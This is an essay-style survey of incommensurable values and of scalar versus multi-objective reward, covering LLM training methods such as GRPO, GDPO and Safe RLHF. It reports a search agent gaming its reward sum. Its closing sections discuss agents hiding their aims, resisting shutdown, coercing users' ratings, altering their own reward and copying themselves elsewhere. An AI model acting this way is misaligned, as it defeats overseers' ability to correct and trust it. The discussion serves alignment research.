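Ruth Chang (2013) complains in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that philosophers use the word "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's usage, two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The example of the two careers establishes only incommensurability in this sense. Options are incomparable if no positive relation holds between them. Raz uses the two words interchangeably.

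Chang thinks that many incommensurable options are still comparable because they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal, but they can still be compared. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make comparable artists incomparable, so every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

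Several philosophers reject this argument. Its form is suspicious, because similar reasoning would prove that a bald man has a full head of hair, since adding one hair never makes the difference. Chang can reply that a gradual change from comparable to incomparable is harder to imagine than a gradual change from bald to not bald, but the argument then depends on that intuition.

The distinction affects what counts as a justified choice. Chang thinks a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, so a choice between incomparable options could not be justified. Raz thinks it could, because a person with good reasons for both careers has a good reason for whichever one they choose. The economist Amartya Sen similarly required only that the chosen option be no worse than any other. On Raz's or Sen's view, a machine can choose between incomparable options without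 fault.

Raz also thinks that some gaps in ranking are part of what people value. Many people would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz concludes that refusing to put a price on companionship is a condition of having it. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than any sum, since people who take the money are not being irrational. On his view, a designer who puts a price on companionship in a reward function has misdescribed it. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

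### Ignorance and vagueness

Some philosophers think that one career is better and we just don't know which. Wang calls this a minority position and considers Sartre's student a counterexample. If these philosophers are right, such cases are no objection to scalar reward. Suppose the legal career is worth 10, and the musical career is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. Both are worth 10 on average, so an agent that maximises expected value is indifferent between them and would choose the legal career if it improved even slightly. Ignorance may explain why a person hesitates over the extra 500 dollars, but an agent with definite probabilities would not hesitate.

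John Broome and others hold that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Counting a borderline man's hairs doesn't settle whether he is bald. On this view, it may be neither true nor false that law is better than music, whereas if the two are incommensurable, it is false. The example of the two careers doesn't rule out vagueness, because a borderline case may still be borderline after a raise of 500 dollars.

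Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability. Suppose the lawyer's salary rises gradually from a level where music is better to one where law is better. If vagueness and incommensurability both exist, there should be a salary in between at which it is false that music is better, but neither true nor false that law is. Broome's "collapsing principle" states that if it is false that one option is better and not false that the other is, then the other is better. Law would then definitely be better at that salary, which contradicts its being a borderline case. Since "better" clearly has borderline cases, Broome rejects incommensurability. The principle is controversial, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the many counterexamples to it weaken his argument.

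Vagueness is easier for a designer to handle than parity. Chang grants in *Human in the Loop!* that if a concept is vague, we may settle a choice by arbitrarily making the concept more precise. A designer could then pick any exact trade-off consistent with the meaning of "better" and write it into a scalar reward.

### Several utilities that must agree

Aumann's theory allows preferences that leave some options unranked, and one way to represent them is with a set of utility functions instead of one. One option is better than another if every function in the set gives it a higher expected value, and the two are equally good if every function gives them the same value. If the functions rank the two options differently, the options are unranked.

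Suppose the legal career pays 100,000 dollars a year and scores 2 out of 10 for fulfilment, while the musical career pays 40,000 and scores 8. One utility function counts a point of fulfilment as worth 8,000 dollars a year and the other counts it as worth 12,000. The table gives the totals in thousands of dollars, with a single weight of 10,000 for comparison.

| Career | Fulfilment at 8,000 a point | Fulfilment at 12,000 a point | Fixed weight of 10,000 a point |
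|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 104 | 136 | 120 |
| Law | 116 | 124 | 120 |
| Law with 500 dollars more | 116.5 | 124.5 | 120.5 |
| Law with 13,000 dollars more | 129 | 137 | 133 |

As in Raz's example, the two functions disagree about law and music even after law's pay rises by 500 dollars. Law becomes better only when the raise exceeds 12,000 dollars. With the fixed weight, law and music tie, so a 500 dollar raise makes law better. Any other fixed weight ranks one career above the other before the raise. A vector reward that reports pay and fulfilment separately therefore has no gaps in its ranking once someone fixes the weights.

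Without any fixed weights, a vector of values leaves too many pairs of options unranked. Music is more fulfilling and law pays more, so neither career dominates, however large the lawyer's raise. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Neither option dominates, since only one includes cake, yet nobody finds the choice hard. Dominance also can't distinguish incomparable options from ones the chooser is indifferent between. The shopper is indifferent between the two baskets of fruit, but neither basket dominates the other. A set of utilities avoids both problems by allowing only some weights.

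Wang proposes an agent that could recognise hard choices by using many reward models with slightly different weights. It would prefer one option to another only if every model ranked that option higher. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible ways of ranking options to the members of a jury. Wang hasn't tested the design and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

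The design also needs exact limits. In the example, a raise of 11,999 dollars leaves the careers unranked, while a raise of 12,001 dollars makes law better. That is hardly more plausible than a single exact weight, and the designer must now defend two numbers instead of one.

Parity's lack of transitivity is not a serious obstacle in itself, although Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that it makes parity especially difficult for robots. In the table, law and music are unranked, and they remain unranked when law pays 500 dollars more, yet the better-paid legal job ranks above the other legal job. Ordinary arithmetic with two utilities reproduces this pattern.

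The set also gives an answer to a puzzle about risk that Caspar Hare published in 2010. Suppose a coin decides your career. One plan gives you law if it lands heads and music if it lands tails, with 500 dollars extra either way. The other gives you music for heads and law for tails, with nothing extra. Whichever way the coin lands, the two plans give you unranked careers, so it is hard to say why the plan with the extra money is better. But that plan has the higher expected value on both functions, 110.5 against 110 on one and 130.5 against 130 on the other, and Hare also favours it.

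### Led step by step into a loss

An agent with gaps in its preferences may be open to exploitation. Suppose a woman has the legal career with the extra 500 dollars, and a broker offers to swap it for the musical career. Neither is better, so she may accept. For the same reason, she may then accept a swap from the musical career to the ordinary legal one, which leaves her with her original career minus 500 dollars a year. If the broker charges her 400 dollars to return to her first job, she is back where she started with less money, and the broker can repeat the cycle.

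Johan Gustafsson used an argument of this kind in 2022 to defend completeness, and then used completeness to defend the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The broker cannot exploit an agent that maximises a single reward. With the fixed weight in the table, such an agent would refuse the first swap, because 120 is less than 120.5.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a reply by Elliott Thornley, that the agent avoids the loss if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. The woman may still take the musical career, but she must then refuse the ordinary legal career, because she has already turned down a better version of it. The philosopher Petersen has formalised a rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from such schemes.

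The rule works, but it makes the agent's choice depend on its past. Two clarinettists with the same job and the same offer should respond differently if only one of them used to have the better legal job. This conflicts with a principle Gustafsson accepts, that rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. A designer would have to add a record of rejected options to the state, as with the other goals that need a memory. That is a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding a sure loss, and it shows that complete preferences are not the only way to avoid one.

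Other replies concern what choosing means. Broome thinks that someone who chooses music over law has also chosen music over any worse legal career, so she should stick to music unless she repudiates her earlier decision. Chang thinks that by committing herself to music, the woman can create a new reason for it, so the careers are no longer on a par when the broker returns. People who commit to a career often come to value it more, but Broome doubts that this always happens.

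### What gaps mean for machines

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* considers cases that the completeness axiom excludes. Happiness and justice may be incomparable, for example, and a walk on the beach and breakfast may have no common measure. The paper quotes Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length. This gives some support to scalar reward, since the designer of a particular task usually chooses the respect in which outcomes are compared. But Raz's two careers remain unranked even when the only question is which would be the better career for one person.

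Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to represent gaps in people's preferences, where a person has not ranked one option against another. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. They model such decisions in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, then compares the values on one scale where possible and leaves the rest unranked, and finally decides. A machine that ignored the gaps might steer people towards the careers or forms of society that its reward function scored highest, before those people had formed a preference. They also suggest that having such gaps could make a machine less inclined to interfere with its own shutdown, but concede that nobody knows how to engineer them at scale.

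Learning the gaps from behaviour would be difficult. Wang points out that someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking it over. The choice looks the same in each case. Adding "incommensurable" as a survey answer would help only if people could reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, which Wang doubts.

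Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and ask people to make them. She accepts that machines will increasingly decide for us, as banking algorithms already do for mortgages. In her view, a machine may toss a coin if it is uncertain or if its options are incomparable, but not if they are on a par. Her reason, as Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, is that people facing a hard choice can commit themselves to one option and so make it better. For example, by committing to Harry, you make him the best person to spend your life with. A machine can predict that you would commit to Harry, but he is not the best choice until you do. Laitinen and Sahlgren likewise deny that fully autonomous robots have this power to create reasons. According to ANU's *Artificial intelligence and value alignment*, an undated lecture notice, work has begun on systems that recognise hard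 choices, including some based on language models.

Chang's ban on coin tosses seems too strict. Her examples of hard choices include whether to have cereal or a doughnut, and few people want a household robot to consult them about every breakfast. Her ban covers only reasons that come from how the options compare, so the robot could still toss a coin to save time. But with that exception the rule forbids very little in minor cases, and in serious cases the machine may have no time to ask. Wang observes that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous as well as pointless.

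### A system that acts still chooses

Every agent, including the car, has to do something, since waiting and asking are also actions. A defender of scalar reward can therefore argue that gaps in the ranking make no difference to behaviour. In the careers example, an agent with the fixed weight of 10,000 dollars a point never chooses a career that both utility functions rank below another, because a career that beats another at 8,000 and at 12,000 dollars a point also beats it at every weight in between. So the agent with a single reward makes no mistakes by the standard of the set of utility functions.

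This is a strong argument about individual choices, although the agent with a set can make some choices that no single weight would produce. Suppose the woman could also teach music, for 67,000 dollars a year and a fulfilment score of 5. Teaching is worth 107 on one function and 127 on the other, so neither law nor music beats it on both. Yet no fixed weight ranks teaching first, just as no weighted sum selects the mixed mine. A coin toss between law and music would do better on average, as with the mines, but she chooses a career only once.

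People can also settle the trade-off before the machine acts. In Wang's example, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. They recorded each rule's effect on total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distance, removed the rules that others dominated, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The chosen rule then automatically ranks the patients for every liver by a single score. People decide between the values, but the system that acts still uses one number. This approach suits decisions that recur often and affect many people, and is less useful for choosing a career or a spouse.

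A single reward can give a machine a reason to ask for help. Suppose an agent believes that the true value of a point of fulfilment is either 8,000 or 12,000 dollars, with equal probability. Without asking, it expects 120,000 dollars a year from either career. If the woman can tell it the true value, it will choose law if the value is 8,000 and music if it is 12,000, for an average of (116,000 + 136,000)/2 = 126,000 dollars. Asking is therefore worth up to 6,000 dollars a year.

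This agent treats the woman's answer as information about a weight that already existed. Once confident of the weight, it would stop asking and choose her next career for her. If she could not answer, it would let a difference of 500 dollars settle the choice. On Chang's account there was no weight to discover, so the agent would be wrong to do either. But Chang also thinks that people's commitments shape what they value afterwards. Someone who has committed herself to music may not find her next career choice hard, and an agent that had inferred a high weight on fulfilment would then often choose as she would.

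## How language-model training combines objectives

Chatbot developers want answers to be correct, safe, brief and polite, and these aims can conflict. Their usual method in 2025 and 2026 is to score each quality separately, combine the scores into one number for the whole answer, and train the model to raise that number. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the main reinforcement learning methods for language models back to one objective, the expected reward of a complete response, and treats combining several aims as one of many choices about how to compute that reward.

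The popularity of this recipe is evidence that one number is good enough for much practical training, but not that it is best, since developers may also use one number because the standard algorithms require it.

### Ways of combining scores

The simplest method is a weighted sum of rewards. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, because format is easier to learn. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a longer sum that rewards the answer, the reasoning steps and the format, and penalizes unsafe content and length. It warns that each part has a side effect. For example, penalizing length may discourage reasoning that the model needs.

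Many developers then use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model gives four answers, and the developers score each for correctness (0 or 1) and fluency (0 to 10). The sums of the two scores are 3, 5, 6 and 8, with an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.08. Answer D, with a sum of 8, has an advantage of (8 − 5.5)/2.08, or 1.20. The table compares this method with normalising each score across the group before adding, and with counting fluency only if the answer is correct.

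| Answer | Correctness | Fluency | Plain sum | Normalised before adding | Fluency counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1.20 | −0.30 | 0.41 |
| B | 1 | 4 | −0.24 | 0.48 | 1.22 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 0.24 | −0.48 | −0.82 |
| D | 0 | 8 | 1.20 | 0.30 | −0.82 |

Adding the raw scores trains the model to give fluent but wrong answers, because fluency scores vary more than four times as much as correctness scores. Normalising the scores first puts a correct answer at the top but still ranks D above A. Doubling the weight on correctness after normalising would fix this, giving A, B, C and D advantages of 0.57, 1.34, −1.34 and −0.57.

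### Normalising each reward

*Two is better than one* (2026) reports a failure like the one in the table's plain-sum column. Its model learned from two rewards, one based on voting among its own answers and the other on its certainty. Combining the rewards before normalising gave the certainty reward about ten times as much influence on the updates as the voting reward, and accuracy fell.

Combining rewards can also lose information, even when they are on the same scale. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) consider two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two aims. If one answer meets neither aim and the other meets one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better answer meets both aims. The researchers propose normalising each reward separately, which changes the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41.

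The paper claims that the method also distinguishes three answers with equal totals when two meet only the first aim and the third meets only the second. But the normalised scores for the two aims are then exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every answer gets an advantage of 0, as under GRPO. That seems right if the aims matter equally.

Liu, Dong and colleagues compared GRPO and separate normalisation on calling external tools, mathematics and programming. In five runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, separate normalisation produced better tool calls and better formatting. In mathematics, where the model also had to keep its answers short, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under separate normalisation. Accuracy on a competition exam was up to 6.3 per cent higher under separate normalisation for one model and 2.3 per cent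 higher for another. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO matched the gains in correct tool calls, but the model never learned the format reliably.

Other groups soon adopted the method. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) used it to train a search agent. *LightningRL* (2026) used it to combine correctness with speed, and found that fewer pairs of answers had nearly equal advantages.

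This is good evidence against one way of adding rewards, but the method still gives each answer a single number. Dividing a reward by its standard deviation effectively changes its weight for each prompt. Suppose the model writes eight answers. If seven have the right format, a right format scores 2.83 more than a wrong one after normalising, but if only four do, it scores 1.87 more. How much correctness the model should give up for good formatting therefore depends on what it currently gets wrong, and is no longer fixed by the developers' weights. Similarly, a Lagrange multiplier that moves during training changes the weight on a constraint.

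Keeping the rewards separate can also help to identify which part of an answer earned which reward, information that a single score for the whole answer does not contain. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, point out that an automatic checker often examines only a few words. Their method runs the model over its own answer with and without the information that a checker uses, and assigns that checker's reward mainly to the words whose predictions change. Models trained this way learned faster and performed better than those trained with the comparison methods on database queries, tool calls and instructions with several requirements.

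### When a model exploits the sum

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that raised its reward by getting worse at its task, which was to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. The reward was an F1 score plus a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, minus penalties for many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how far an answer overlaps with the reference answer.

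Around step 500 of training, the model's answers to new questions exactly matched the reference about 26.8 per cent of the time. By step 1,000 the reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9 per cent. The model had learned to get reward for good searching without finding the right answer. Training collapsed around step 1,302, and collapsed again after Verma doubled the maximum answer length, which suggests that the length limit was not the cause. The size of the fall in exact matches is uncertain because the experiments were small and, according to the book, some of its early tests had too few questions to rank similar models reliably.

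Liu, Dong and colleagues found that giving correctness more weight does not always work when one aim is much easier than another, because the model may concentrate on the easy aim regardless of the weights.

Verma instead put the other four parts behind a gate, a factor that is 0 when the answer is wrong:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonus − penalties), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If the bonus minus the penalties is 0.6, a fully correct answer earns 1 + 0.73 × 0.6, or about 1.44, while a completely wrong one earns 0. Under the plain sum, the wrong answer would have earned 0.6, more than the 0.5 earned by a half-right answer with no bonus. With the gate, the half-right answer still earns 0.5 and beats the wrong one. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped and that a version without the gate performed worse.

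The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether it follows one search or twenty repeated searches. If almost every answer is wrong, almost every reward is 0 and the model has little to learn from. Verma recommends training such a model on examples first or giving partial credit.

A gate that opens gradually is useful mainly because it lets a nearly correct answer earn part of the bonus. Verma prefers such a gate partly to keep the reward differentiable, but that is a weak reason because these algorithms weight each answer by its reward and never differentiate the reward. Other developers use abrupt gates. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to give several different answers to one question, and sets all its rewards to 0 if any two answers are the same. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*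 (2026) combines separate normalisation with a gate that depends on the prompt and a veto against exploitation.

A vector reward would not obviously have prevented the search agent's failure. Verma's program already computed the five scores separately. The fault was in the rule that combined them, and the rule that worked also produces one number. Any algorithm that kept the scores separate would still have needed a rule for deciding whether a well-behaved wrong answer is better than a half-right one.

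The experiments support using several scores. A model rewarded only for correctness searched excessively and collapsed, and Verma stopped that run around step 600. Verma also tried four times to normalise the five parts of the reward separately, using a method developed independently of NVIDIA's, but none of these runs beat the gated reward. Verma attributes this to correctness, support from the texts and search penalties rising and falling together, so that the separate signals partly cancel. But one of the four runs crashed and another ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence against normalisation in general.

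### Rubrics and strict priorities

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, so developers often write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have another language model mark each answer against it. *EvoIdeator* (2026) used a nine-item checklist to train a 4-billion-parameter model to propose scientific research. Five items were primary, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four were secondary, such as good writing and the right length. Each item was scored 0 or 1.

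In the paper's printed formula, a proposal that meets at least four primary items gets a reward equal to the number of primary items it meets. Any other proposal gets a reward equal to the total number of items it meets. The paper calls its reward lexicographic, but this formula is not. The table compares the formula with a weighted sum that counts each primary item five times.

| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Printed formula | Five times primary plus secondary |
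|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |

Under the printed formula, a proposal that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones would lose reward if it met another primary item. A perfect proposal earns less than the first proposal in the table. By contrast, the weighted sum always puts primary items first, because one more primary item adds more reward than all four secondary items together. A single number can therefore express the intended priority on a short checklist.

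The trained model nevertheless improved in method and in handling risks. The researchers tested it on 96 research questions, with a different model as the judge. After one round of written feedback, 58 per cent of its proposals had a sound method, compared with 39 per cent for the untrained model, and 35 per cent dealt properly with risks, compared with 19 per cent. Only 18 per cent kept to the required length, compared with 33 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the priority on scientific rigour.

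These results provide little evidence about lexicographic rewards. The main comparisons vary the training and the written feedback, and none tests the reward against a plain sum. The trained model's first drafts met only about 1.5 of the five primary items on average, so the special rule for meeting four or more would rarely have applied to drafts like these, and their reward was mostly a plain count of all nine items.

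### Safe RLHF and its successors

Developers can also set a limit on harm. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people compare the same answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness (*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The developers fit a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harmlessness comparisons. The objective is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm at or below a threshold (*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 2025). In practice, the algorithm weights harm with a Lagrange multiplier, which it adjusts during training.

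The language model still receives one number per answer, but the developers can set a limit on harm without first deciding how much helpfulness would offset a unit of harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends treating safety as a hard constraint whenever possible, especially in medicine, law and the control of physical systems, because a penalty that is just one term in the reward may be too weak.

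Safe RLHF limits average harm, so many harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. Several successors address this weakness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model that runs during training, including those used only for exploration, to meet all the limits.

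Other successors to Safe RLHF try to simplify it or reduce its computation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) objects that it needs three trained models, which takes a lot of memory and computation. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty, so developers don't have to adjust a multiplier.

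Safe RLHF differs from ordinary RLHF in both its data and its objective, so comparing the two can't by itself show that separate objectives are better. Its labellers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the two models trained on those judgements could also be combined in an ordinary weighted sum. To isolate the effect of the constraint on harm, researchers would have to compare Safe RLHF with the best such sum.

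### Training on more than one reward

Adikari and colleagues also compared LEMUR, which learns a separate reward from each teacher, with methods that combine the teachers' preferences. They tested these methods on simulated robots and a lunar lander, not language models. Two programmed teachers with conflicting preferences judged pairs of movements. In the running tasks, for example, one teacher preferred speed and the other a slow, energy-saving gait. One baseline pooled all the judgements into a single reward model, and another learned a reward for each teacher and trained on the average. Both made almost no progress, unlike LEMUR.

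The scoring favours LEMUR, because it trains six policies and each teacher's score comes from whichever policy scores highest for that teacher. Suppose one policy gives the teachers 10 and 0, another gives them 0 and 10, and a compromise gives them 6 each. The first two together score 10 for each teacher, although no single policy does. PbMORL is the fairer comparison because it also trains six policies, though it pools the teachers' judgements. On a standard measure of the range and quality of the trade-offs found, LEMUR clearly outperformed PbMORL in one of four tasks, and the two were within one standard deviation of each other in the rest. Each LEMUR policy also learns from a weighted sum, so the experiment supports learning the teachers' rewards separately and training several policies on different mixtures of them.

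In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind and New York University propose replacing the usual single reward with a probability distribution over reward functions. The model writes several answers, and only the best answer under each possible reward function counts.

Suppose a user is equally likely to want answer A or answer B. A single averaged reward gives each answer 0.5, so always giving A is as good as varying. If the model writes two answers and only the better one counts, always giving A still scores 0.5, but choosing A or B at random each time scores 0.75, because three times in four at least one answer is the one the user wants. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, an even mixture is the only optimal policy. No fixed reward for individual answers can have this effect,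 for the same reason that none can make an even mix of rock, paper and scissors the only optimal strategy. Training this way requires developers to supply the distribution of rewards, and it suits uses where someone can choose among several answers.

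## Whether a scalar reward can produce safe behaviour

The search agent that learned to collect its bonuses without finding answers did little harm beyond wasting some computing time. Vamplew and colleagues worry about the same failure in a system with general competence. Silver and colleagues offer the pebble collector as a hopeful example, but Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent is told to make as many paperclips as possible. The agent enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource because nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

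Less capable systems can cause trouble in the same way. In another of their examples, software agents store and trade the green energy that households generate. Each agent tries to keep one household comfortable and its bills low, and it may do best by bluffing in its bids or manipulating the market. A designer could subtract reward for dishonest bids, and the dispute is about whether to combine such penalties with the agent's other goals in one number or keep them separate. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Sutton told its authors after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

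### What separate objectives make possible

Vamplew and colleagues argue that a system with separate objectives can recognise situations it is not equipped to handle. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost output. If it also tracks its own uncertainty, it can call a responsible person or shut the factory down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report what it did, so that people can review the decision.

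The parrot example is a good argument for making an agent uncertain about its reward, but not for vector rewards specifically. The agent that didn't know how much a point of fulfilment was worth also had a reason to ask, even though it maximised a single number. A factory controller could likewise be unsure which of several scalar rewards is right.

The argument about explanation is stronger. A robot that predicts time and collisions separately can report that going left takes a few seconds longer than going right but halves the chance of hitting somebody, whereas one that has learned only a combined score can report only that left scored higher. Logging the separate scores, as Verma's program did for the search agent, would help people diagnose a past mistake but would not show what the robot expected when it chose.

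*Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* adds that, in its authors' work on side effects, tuning an agent to behave safely was sometimes much harder and slower with one objective than with several. Vamplew and colleagues don't claim that any of this would be enough to make a superhuman system safe, since such a system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they can't follow.

### A penalty is a price

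Suppose the designer of the pebble collector subtracts 100 from its reward each time it digs up a protected beach. The agent leaves a beach with 80 pebbles alone, but digs up one with 500 because it still gains 400. Raising the penalty to 1,000 protects that beach, but only until the agent builds a better digger, and it doesn't protect a large enough beach at all. As the agent becomes more capable, more violations bring a net gain, even though nobody has changed the reward.

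The designer can set a safe price if there is a limit to what the agent can earn. If it earns between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its return can't exceed 100, so a penalty of 101 outweighs any gain from a certain and immediate violation. Two gaps remain:

- An act with a 1 per cent chance of a violation costs only 1.01 on average, so the agent will take that risk for any larger gain.
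- A certain violation 100 steps from now costs only about 37 today, so the agent will accept it in exchange for 40 in the meantime.

### When safety always comes first

If safety has strict priority, no benefit can justify even a tiny increase in risk. That is why the taxi never leaves its garage, and imprecise risk estimates make the problem worse. Suppose a hospital robot can carry medicine along a main corridor or through a much slower tunnel. It estimates the chance of injuring somebody at 10 in a billion for the corridor and 9 in a billion for the tunnel. No robot can measure risks that finely, so the difference is probably noise, but a strict ranking still sends the robot through the tunnel. Two estimates almost never tie exactly, so the robot would hardly ever consider how quickly the patients need their medicine.

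The obvious remedy is to ignore small differences in risk. The robot could treat two options as equally safe if their injury rates differ by no more than one per million trips, and then pick the one that delivers more.

| Option | Injuries per million trips | Doses delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Tunnel | 0.6 | 1 |
| Corridor | 1.2 | 2 |

The robot now prefers the tunnel to staying parked and the corridor to the tunnel. But it prefers staying parked to the corridor, because those two differ by 1.2. No reward can represent this cycle of preferences.

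The designer could instead tell the robot to choose the most useful option within one injury per million of the safest one available. The robot then takes the tunnel, but if it can't stay parked, the tunnel becomes the safest option and the robot switches to the corridor. A fixed limit of one injury per million avoids both problems, but it creates a sharp cutoff, and someone has to justify where it is set. Separate rewards make all these rules easier to write down, but the designer still has to choose which rule to use.

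### Correcting the reward along the way

Silver and Sutton accept that, on the face of it, people can't steer an AI that pursues a single signal. They propose keeping the reward scalar but letting it change. A neural network observes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward as one number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user wants to get fitter, or be an exam result if they want to learn Spanish. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the network learns from these reports. The agent maximises the current reward while the network adjusts that reward to make the user more satisfied.

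Silver and Sutton argue that changing an agent's reward in response to signs of human concern would stop a paperclip maximiser before it consumed the Earth's resources. People similarly revise the goals they set each other after seeing somebody game the system. Silver and Sutton say that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and they admit that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

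Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with that paper that powerful AI will come from agents that learn by reinforcement, but thinks its plan for rewarding them would fail. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and prevent them from switching the agent off. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent can force the user to give good ratings. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit", and adjusting the mixture of signals doesn't help if every mixture rewards something dangerous.

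Byrnes also doubts that developers could keep correcting an agent. At present, they watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working for a while, but an agent that plans well enough would treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle, and might hide its aims until they could no longer stop it.

Another difficulty is that such agents usually judge plans by values learned from past rewards, not by the reward itself. Many people avoid addictive drugs even though taking them would be very rewarding, and some people with an addiction take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding. An agent might similarly alter its own reward to protect aims that its designers never intended. Correcting the agent afterwards would be too late if its plan was to copy itself to another computer.

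Byrnes doesn't compare scalar rewards with vector ones, but a hundred signals with adjustable weights are effectively a vector reward. The overseer whom Vamplew and colleagues describe would adjust the weights in much the same way, so Byrnes's objection, if right, counts against both proposals. The objection is a prediction about agents much more capable than any he had seen, and he accepts that the apparent kindness of language models, which learned from human text, is mostly genuine. He thinks a reward that would make an agent care about people probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

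### Whether reward becomes the goal

The paperclip argument assumes that an agent trained on a reward will try to maximise it. Turner (2022) disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but it has no reason to, because its training has taught it to put rubbish away and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead.

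Turner argues that an agent trained with reward need not adopt reward as its goal. The usual objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet animals mostly don't pursue that as a goal. Selecting for high reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanied it, such as clean floors in the case of a cleaning robot. He concludes that designers should ask what kind of thinking each reward will strengthen, instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise.

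Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly without learning a model of the world. He grants that an algorithm would pursue reward if it tried everything and learned the exact value of every situation, but thinks no real agent could explore so thoroughly and survive. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who thinks reward is the goal for a broad range of algorithms. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward before anyone trains them with it.

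If Turner is even partly right, a penalty of 100 discourages the pebble collector from digging on the protected beaches where it trains, rather than serving as an amount it weighs against the pebbles before each dig. The agent might then learn to avoid all protected beaches, whatever they contain, or only those that look like the ones in training. The theorems about which policies a reward ranks highest don't settle which it will learn, and the same would be true with a vector reward.

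### Agents that accept being switched off

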